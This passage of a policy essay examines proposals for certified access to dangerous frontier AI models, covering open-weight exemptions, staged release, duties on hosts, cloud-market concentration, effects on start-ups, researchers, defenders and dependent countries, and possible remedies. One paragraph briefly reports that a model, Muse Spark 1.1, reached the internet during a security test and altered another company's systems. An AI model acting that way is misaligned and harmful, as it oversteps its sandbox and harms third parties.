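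The exemption also followed a lobbying campaign. In July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and the list grew to 77 companies and organisations. They argued that open models keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders the same tools as attackers. Many signatories would benefit. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models. Anthropic, which did not sign, would gain from limits on its open competitors. According to ComplexDiscovery, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never sought a ban but wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

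MacCarthy gives a good example of the problem with exempting open-weight models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported framework, the government would review closed models but not open-weight ones, even though Meta could withdraw only a closed model.

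An exemption for open-weight models does limited damage in a voluntary review, which developers can refuse anyway, but it would be a serious loophole in a certified-access law. A developer could avoid certified hosts by publishing its model's weights, so the law would apply least to models that can't be recalled after release.

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower exemption. Open-source developers can skip two of the four basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. A certified-access law could similarly leave most open models alone and require testing only for those near the frontier, before their developers publish the weights.

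### Staged release

A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights, first offering the model through a hosted service or to selected testers, then publishing the weights if nothing alarming turns up. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that each step towards openness require credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai itself, say that warning thresholds should be stricter for open models because a hosted service can use monitoring and bans to reduce some of the risk.

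Chinese developers already briefly delay releasing model weights. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Two weeks is long enough for a basic test, as the British and American institutes showed with K3, but far too short to repair the flaws the model finds. The institutes also had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing.

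Longer stages would help more. In the earlier example, defenders with a three-month gap were one month short, so releasing the weights one month later would have been enough. The hosted service would need to check its customers during that month, because otherwise attackers could use the model through the API and the delay wouldn't protect anyone.

A national law can impose a longer stage only on developers within its reach. If the United States had made Amazon hold back Ergo for four months, anyone who wanted an open model could have downloaded K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. The regulator should therefore compare a new open model with those already available. If the new model adds little, a delay would cost its developer sales without making anyone safer. A delay makes more sense for the first open model with a particular dangerous ability.

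### Duties on hosts

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still regulate the companies that store or run them, but it would need different rules for different kinds of host.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face could check uploads against the public list of restricted models, remove copies, and warn other hubs. They could also let approved researchers download a listed model after an identity check. Altered versions would be harder to find because people publish many variants under new names, and Hugging Face hosted more than two million models in 2025. Requiring hubs to compare files with known weights would catch simple copies, but a regulator should not punish a hub for missing a deliberately disguised one.

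Services that run open models for paying customers are easier to regulate because they know which models they offer and can see the requests. The law could therefore require the same certificate for a restricted open model as for a closed one. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 makes a similar distinction. People may download and run the model themselves, but companies with high revenue from selling access to it need a separate agreement. But licences are not enough by themselves. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for military purposes in China although the licence forbade it.

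Companies that only rent out chips should have a lighter duty, because they normally can't tell which model a customer is running. They could respond to warnings about particular accounts and verify customers who rent enough hardware to run a very large model. Verification would miss smaller models such as GLM-5.3 unless the threshold were as low as a single server, which would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses.

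These duties would mostly stop casual misusers, as would the takedowns that hubs can already carry out. The case for the duties is strongest in the first weeks after release, while few people have copies and defenders are still repairing software. The duties could expire with the model's listing.

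## Who loses access and who gains power

Certified access would affect far more honest organisations than dangerous ones. A small cloud company might fail to get a certificate, and a hospital in Portugal might lose a model its security team relied on because an American official had switched it off. The largest cloud companies would probably gain customers, and whoever approved those customers would gain political influence.

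### The three largest clouds

Three companies already dominate the market for rented computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS received 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Oracle and Alibaba came next with 4 percent each.

The combined market share of the top three cloud providers has hardly changed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* shows it rising from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, and by 2026 it was back to about 61 percent. Newer companies are growing quickly in a market that expanded by 55 percent in a year. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had 3 percent of the market, while Anthropic and the chip-rental company CoreWeave had 2 percent each. These figures cover every kind of cloud computing, including websites and payroll systems, so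 they are only a rough guide to who would host restricted models.

The big three also own parts of the companies whose models they sell:

| Cloud company | Investment in Anthropic | Investment in OpenAI | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 percent, without votes | $50 billion, for an estimated 5 percent | Nova |
| Google | 13.4 percent, without votes | – | Gemini |
| Microsoft | A smaller investor | $11.9 billion paid by June 2026 | MAI |

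Lichtenberg (2026) reports the Anthropic stakes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, and Mwachia (2026) reports Amazon's stake in OpenAI in *Amazon Deepens AI Bet With $50 Billion OpenAI Investment*. The Microsoft figure comes from *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a Chinese news report by 陆 (2026). 陆 also reports that Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive arrangement in April, so OpenAI can now offer its models on other platforms.

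Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that the three companies keep a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms.

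These ties would make it harder for a cloud company to check customers fairly. Amazon could be vetting a customer who wants to use Claude while its sales staff try to sell that customer Amazon's own model, Nova.

A warning from a company with so many interests is also hard to interpret. Amazon reported the weakness in Fable's safeguards that led to the June shutdown. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, points out that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon might have wanted to hurt a competitor, but the shutdown also stopped its own sales of Fable and threatened the value of its stake in Anthropic, so its researchers may simply have found something that worried them. An outside assessor could have examined their evidence without guessing at their motives.

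### Small hosts and economies of scale

Critics argue that licensing protects the largest companies. Much of the cost of a certificate is fixed, so it takes a bigger share of a small host's income. The imaginary company in Ohio would have needed six years to recover the cost of meeting the federal security standard. Large companies also know the officials who write the rules. Stan reports that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed its unpublished review framework in August.

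Some newcomers could afford the security controls. CoreWeave's 2 percent share of a $168 billion quarterly market is about $3.4 billion, so it could easily pay $3 million for them. The companies at risk are much smaller, and they could lose more than their sales of restricted models, because a customer that needs one restricted model may prefer to buy all its models from the same host.

The best answer to the critics is that security really is cheaper at scale. A team that watches for intruders costs about the same whether the host has 1,000 customers or 100,000. Fewer hosts also means fewer copies of the weights to steal. Suppose that each host has a 1 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, and that the risks are independent:

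With 3 hosts: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 percent

With 30 hosts: 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent

If each of the 30 hosts had a 3 percent chance of theft instead, perhaps because they were smaller and less experienced, the chance of at least one theft would be about 60 percent. These percentages are invented, but the problem is real because a thief needs only one copy.

Large hosts may run the same software in every data centre, so a single flaw could expose every copy of a model they hold. Their failures also affect more people. In October 2025, human errors at AWS and Microsoft caused outages that kept some people out of their bank accounts and took down an airline's website, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology.

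Economies of scale therefore justify storing the weights in few places, but not having few sellers. The Ohio company could register as a reseller and sell access to a model that a larger host runs. It would then need protection from the host, which could raise the prices it charges the reseller or take the reseller's customers.

### Start-ups

Start-ups already find it hard to switch cloud providers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes a typical case in which a young company receives free credits from one provider, builds its product with that provider's tools, and later finds that moving its data elsewhere would cost thousands of dollars. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also found that the largest providers put big companies in which they had invested ahead of smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips.

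Certified access would make switching even harder, because a start-up could move only to another certified host. If its host refused it after a customer check, it might not find another. New companies are also more likely to fail these checks because they lack a long record.

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both limited their strongest hacking models to chosen partners, leaving out security start-ups, according to Leicht's *Cut Off*. Leicht expects such restrictions to become normal. Most small companies would then get the newest models only inside finished products, such as chatbots, while a few rich start-ups could hire the lawyers and lobbyists needed for direct access.

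Small customers could lose access partly because chips are scarce. A company that sells ordinary software loses almost nothing by adding another customer, but every extra user of a frontier model takes up computing power that someone else wants. A host with too few chips has little reason to spend time checking a customer that will buy very little.

Leicht's prediction looks too pessimistic for most start-ups so far. Fable 5.2 went on general sale in November, so an accounting software company could use it as soon as a bank could. The worst-affected companies are those that need the restricted abilities, such as a new security firm competing with an approved partner.

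Many start-ups rely on open-weight models instead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of respondents ran most of their working software on open models. They mainly used American hosts or their own hardware. The survey appeared in a lobbying letter, so it may overstate how common this is. But if it is roughly right, requiring a certificate to host the strongest open models could affect more start-ups than restricting Mythos.

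### Independent researchers

Researchers outside the AI companies check whether models are as safe as their developers say. Under certified access, they might need permission from the company whose product they wanted to criticise.

The evidence here is mostly anecdotal. In the June dispute, for example, CEPA reports that Anthropic privately showed Amazon's research to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, who concluded that the controls on Fable "harm US cybersecurity". Her assessment was useful to the public, but she could make it only because Anthropic chose to show her the research. Anthropic had no obligation to show it to an expert likely to side with the government.

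Researchers who test safeguards look like attackers because they try to get models to do forbidden things. A host might close a researcher's account, and if hosts shared warnings about customers, the researcher could lose access everywhere.

A law could also give researchers more protection than they have now. At present a developer can refuse a critic access for any reason or none. The law could give qualified researchers the right to apply for access and to appeal a refusal to someone outside the company.

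### Defenders with little money or staff

Woodward and Rogoyski are especially worried about organisations that run old computer systems with few staff. Attackers with AI can break into these systems more cheaply, but the organisations often can't use AI to defend themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in March 2026 that one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about £65 using one of the best public models. No model completed the attack then, though later ones did.

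Certified access could protect a small hospital that never used a restricted model. The hospital runs much the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so when an approved partner such as Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw, the hospital receives the fix, though it still has to install it. But nobody else is likely to look for flaws in a fifteen-year-old program that only this hospital uses. To find those flaws, the hospital would need its own access to a restricted model or an outside firm with access.

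Withdrawing a model can also hurt defenders. CEPA argues that the request at the centre of the June dispute amounted to "fix this code", and that security staff repeat the same cycle of finding, fixing and testing every day. The shutdown therefore took away a tool they used for ordinary repairs.

Paying for access may be easier than finding people to act on the results. Anthropic promised its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of up to $500,000 for each of about 200 organisations. The same sum would give 10,000 small hospitals, banks and utilities $10,000 each. At the $85 that British testers estimated for a simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, $10,000 would pay for about 118 attempts. A newer model might cost more, but a small hospital would probably run short of staff to read the results and repair the machines long before it used up its credits. A regional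 team serving fifty hospitals would likely do more good than fifty separate accounts.

### Countries that depend on American models

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June shutdown turned a theoretical danger into a real one. It showed that a government can withdraw a running model by administrative order, without notice and usually without compensation under the customer's contract. Most companies' emergency plans did not cover this, because they assumed that a supplier that went offline would be trying to restore service, and here the law forbade the supplier to do so.

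A government can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get an AI partnership with the United States. Leicht expects American officials to bring model access into unrelated negotiations, as they have done with intelligence and trade. China could do the same with its companies' future models.

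Woodward and Rogoyski compare restricted access to AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies will pay for a duplicate system when they can't fully trust a promise of access.

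The comparison explains why governments want their own models better than it explains how they could get them. A navigation satellite is useful for many years, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within months. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, developing a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of the final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If a country began with a $500 million programme and costs kept growing at that rate, it would need:

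2027: $500 million × 2.4 = $1.2 billion

2028: $1.2 billion × 2.4 ≈ $2.9 billion

A country trying to keep up would also need researchers whom the leading companies were trying to hire. Estimates of the cost may be too high, since outsiders have tended to overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses, but few countries could keep up even at half the price. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

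Many national AI projects also depend on American partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70 percent of such projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that buys American chips to avoid relying on American models still depends on American suppliers.

They recommend a mixture of measures instead:

| Measure | What it protects against | Main weakness |
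|---|---|---|
| Agreements between governments that guarantee access, with published criteria and advance consultation | Sudden withdrawal for political reasons | The supplying country can break its promise |
| Local computers that run models for government and essential services | Loss of a foreign cloud service | The chips still come from abroad |
| Open-weight models stored in the country | Loss of every closed model | They are usually behind the frontier, and their safeguards can fail |
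| At least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries | One company or government cutting off service | Higher costs, and a Chinese supplier may raise security concerns |

Local hosting would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many countries could afford. The government would need to store its own copy of the weights, because a download site can close too, and regularly practise switching over to it. The weights would be little use without the hardware to run them, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

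This plan seems sensible, and the fallback has improved since the plan was written in August, now that an open model performs about as well as Mythos 5 on some hacking tests. The plan would soften the effect of losing American models, but a hospital would still have worse tools than before.

Leicht proposes a way to make access guarantees more credible. An allied country would offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contract guaranteeing access to the best models. If the companies broke the contract, the country could cut off the power, which would give them a reason to lobby their own government against restrictions. The plan might work for a country with plenty of energy, but the US government could still order a shutdown, and the country would hurt its own users if it turned off the data centre.

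After the shutdown, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Britain was already concerned about dependence before June and continued with plans it had largely made by then, so its programmes are weak evidence that the shutdown changed British policy. It had launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI companies in April, and its June hardware plan included a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. A group of British companies was also training an open-weight national model for release in late 2026. Britain kept working closely with the United States, and the two countries' AI institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July.

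Some countries would also struggle to supervise a certified host. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) counted the data centre regions of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. Only 39 countries had such a region, and 30 had one that offered the types of AI chip counted in the study. Companies have built many data centres since then, but a country without any can't send inspectors to check how a host guards its weights or treats customers, so it would have to trust another government's certificate.

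### Power over the customer list

An official who approves customers can reward allies and punish critics without announcing it. Suppose a newspaper critical of the president and a company friendly to the president both apply to use a restricted model to protect their networks. Officials approve the company in a week but ask the newspaper for more documents three times. The newspaper can't appeal, because nobody has refused its application. Officials could also pressure a host to turn the newspaper away by reminding the host that its own certificate is due for renewal.

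Applications for access would be valuable information. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research showing that a state at the centre of a network can watch the traffic as well as cut it off. A regulator that read every application would learn which organisations were worried about which weaknesses, and an intelligence agency might want to use those weaknesses before anyone fixed them.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its software for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The export controls followed in June. CEPA sees a pattern in which the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request.

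This doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment. Officials had received a technical warning, they also asked OpenAI to limit a model, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. But because officials had published no criteria, neither they nor Anthropic could show whether the company had been treated fairly.

Leaving the choice to companies has different dangers. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members without publishing criteria or allowing outside appeals, and Leicht observes that the early list consisted of American corporations and left out allied governments. A company in this position is making foreign policy, but voters can't remove its executives if it chooses badly. It might have to decide which of two rival governments gets a powerful hacking model first, or whether to cut off a democratic ally whose leader has begun to ignore the courts.

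But a company has less power over any one customer than a government does. A bank that Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI, while a government can forbid both companies to serve the bank and prosecute anyone who disobeys. Dividing the decision would be safer. Congress could set the criteria, hosts could apply them to individual customers, and a tribunal could hear complaints about delays as well as refusals. Officials who wanted to block a particular customer would have to give the tribunal a written reason.

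The arrangement that news outlets described in July had the disadvantages of both approaches. Officials reportedly influenced the lists, but the companies remained formally responsible for them, so a rejected customer could not easily tell whom to challenge.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

No single remedy deals with market power and political power together.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
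|---|---|---|
| Several certifiers | A rejected host can apply elsewhere, and officials can't exclude it through one office | Hosts may choose the most lenient certifier |
| Equal terms for qualified customers | Hosts that favour their own products and investments | Hosts may accept doubtful customers to avoid lawsuits |
| Reserved access for researchers and defenders | Critics and small organisations that hosts would otherwise ignore | Scarce chips, and more accounts to protect |
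| Expiry dates | Restrictions that outlast the danger | Repeated testing, and a risk of lifting a restriction by accident |
| Regulating developers as companies | Burdens on small firms, and disputes about which models to cover | Little control over who uses a model |

Having several certifiers would help a host that had angered one of them, because it could apply to another. It wouldn't help if the government still made every final decision, or if the problem was the list of restricted models. An appeal to an independent tribunal would protect hosts more reliably, without encouraging them to look for the most lenient certifier.

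**Equal terms** have long been required of some companies under American law. Issues in Science and Technology describes rules that required railways and telephone companies to serve everyone on reasonable terms and without discrimination. For restricted models, the duty would cover only customers that had passed the checks. A host could still discriminate through the checks, so it should have to publish how long they take for its own customers and for resellers' customers.

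The law would also have to protect hosts that refuse customers in good faith, because they might otherwise approve suspicious customers to avoid lawsuits. But broader protection would make it easier for hosts to disguise favouritism as caution.

Issues in Science and Technology also proposes making Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, much as earlier laws stopped railways from owning coal mines. This would remove the conflict of interest much more thoroughly, but it would be an enormous change to make for a few restricted models. Developers are also becoming cloud companies themselves, as the market shares of Anthropic and SpaceX show. A less drastic proposal would require cloud companies to let customers transfer their data quickly and without charge. That would help a start-up whose host treated it badly or lost its certificate, with little risk to security.

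Some users could have reserved access that continues during a suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to keep serving security agencies, operators of essential services and emergency response teams in allied countries even when they cut off everyone else. Someone would have to choose these organisations in advance, which would create another list open to dispute. Researchers should have a separate quota, because in a crisis a host would almost always give power stations priority over researchers who criticise it.

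Expiry dates can reduce or increase political pressure, depending on what expires. Officials have to justify keeping a restriction that lapses after a year, but a host whose certificate lapses every year has a reason to please officials before each renewal. A fair compromise would require yearly inspections but keep the old certificate valid until the regulator gave a written decision.

**Regulating developers as companies** is a larger change. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. In its example, the rules would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Start-ups would be exempt, and American regulators could concentrate on perhaps five to ten firms.

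The main reason given for basing rules on a company's spending is that its budget changes more slowly than its technology. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many larger ones. It was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to meet the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered it automatically.

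Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous ability triggers the rules, developers have a reason not to test for it. This is a serious problem for certified access, because a developer could lose most of its customers by reporting an alarming test result. Under company-level regulation, the developer would have the same duties whatever its tests found.

They compare AI with banking, where a careless company can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product separately. A hosted model is more like a bank account, since the provider can change it at any time. But drug regulators also oversee companies by registering distributors and pharmacies, so regulating products and regulating companies can work together.

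The duties could range from regular public disclosures to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face. They could also cover problems that a list of restricted models would miss, such as careless protection of research secrets or dangerous models that developers use only internally.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious because there are so few large developers. They have no good answer for dangerous models from companies that spend less than the threshold. They write that strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favor spending heavily on protecting essential infrastructure instead.

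Company-level rules would work better for testing, internal use and preventing theft from the developer. They would also spare the Ohio host and give officials no customer list to manipulate. But a developer could follow every rule and still sell a powerful hacking model to a criminal with a convincing website, so someone would still have to check the customers for a model as dangerous as Mythos 5 was in June.
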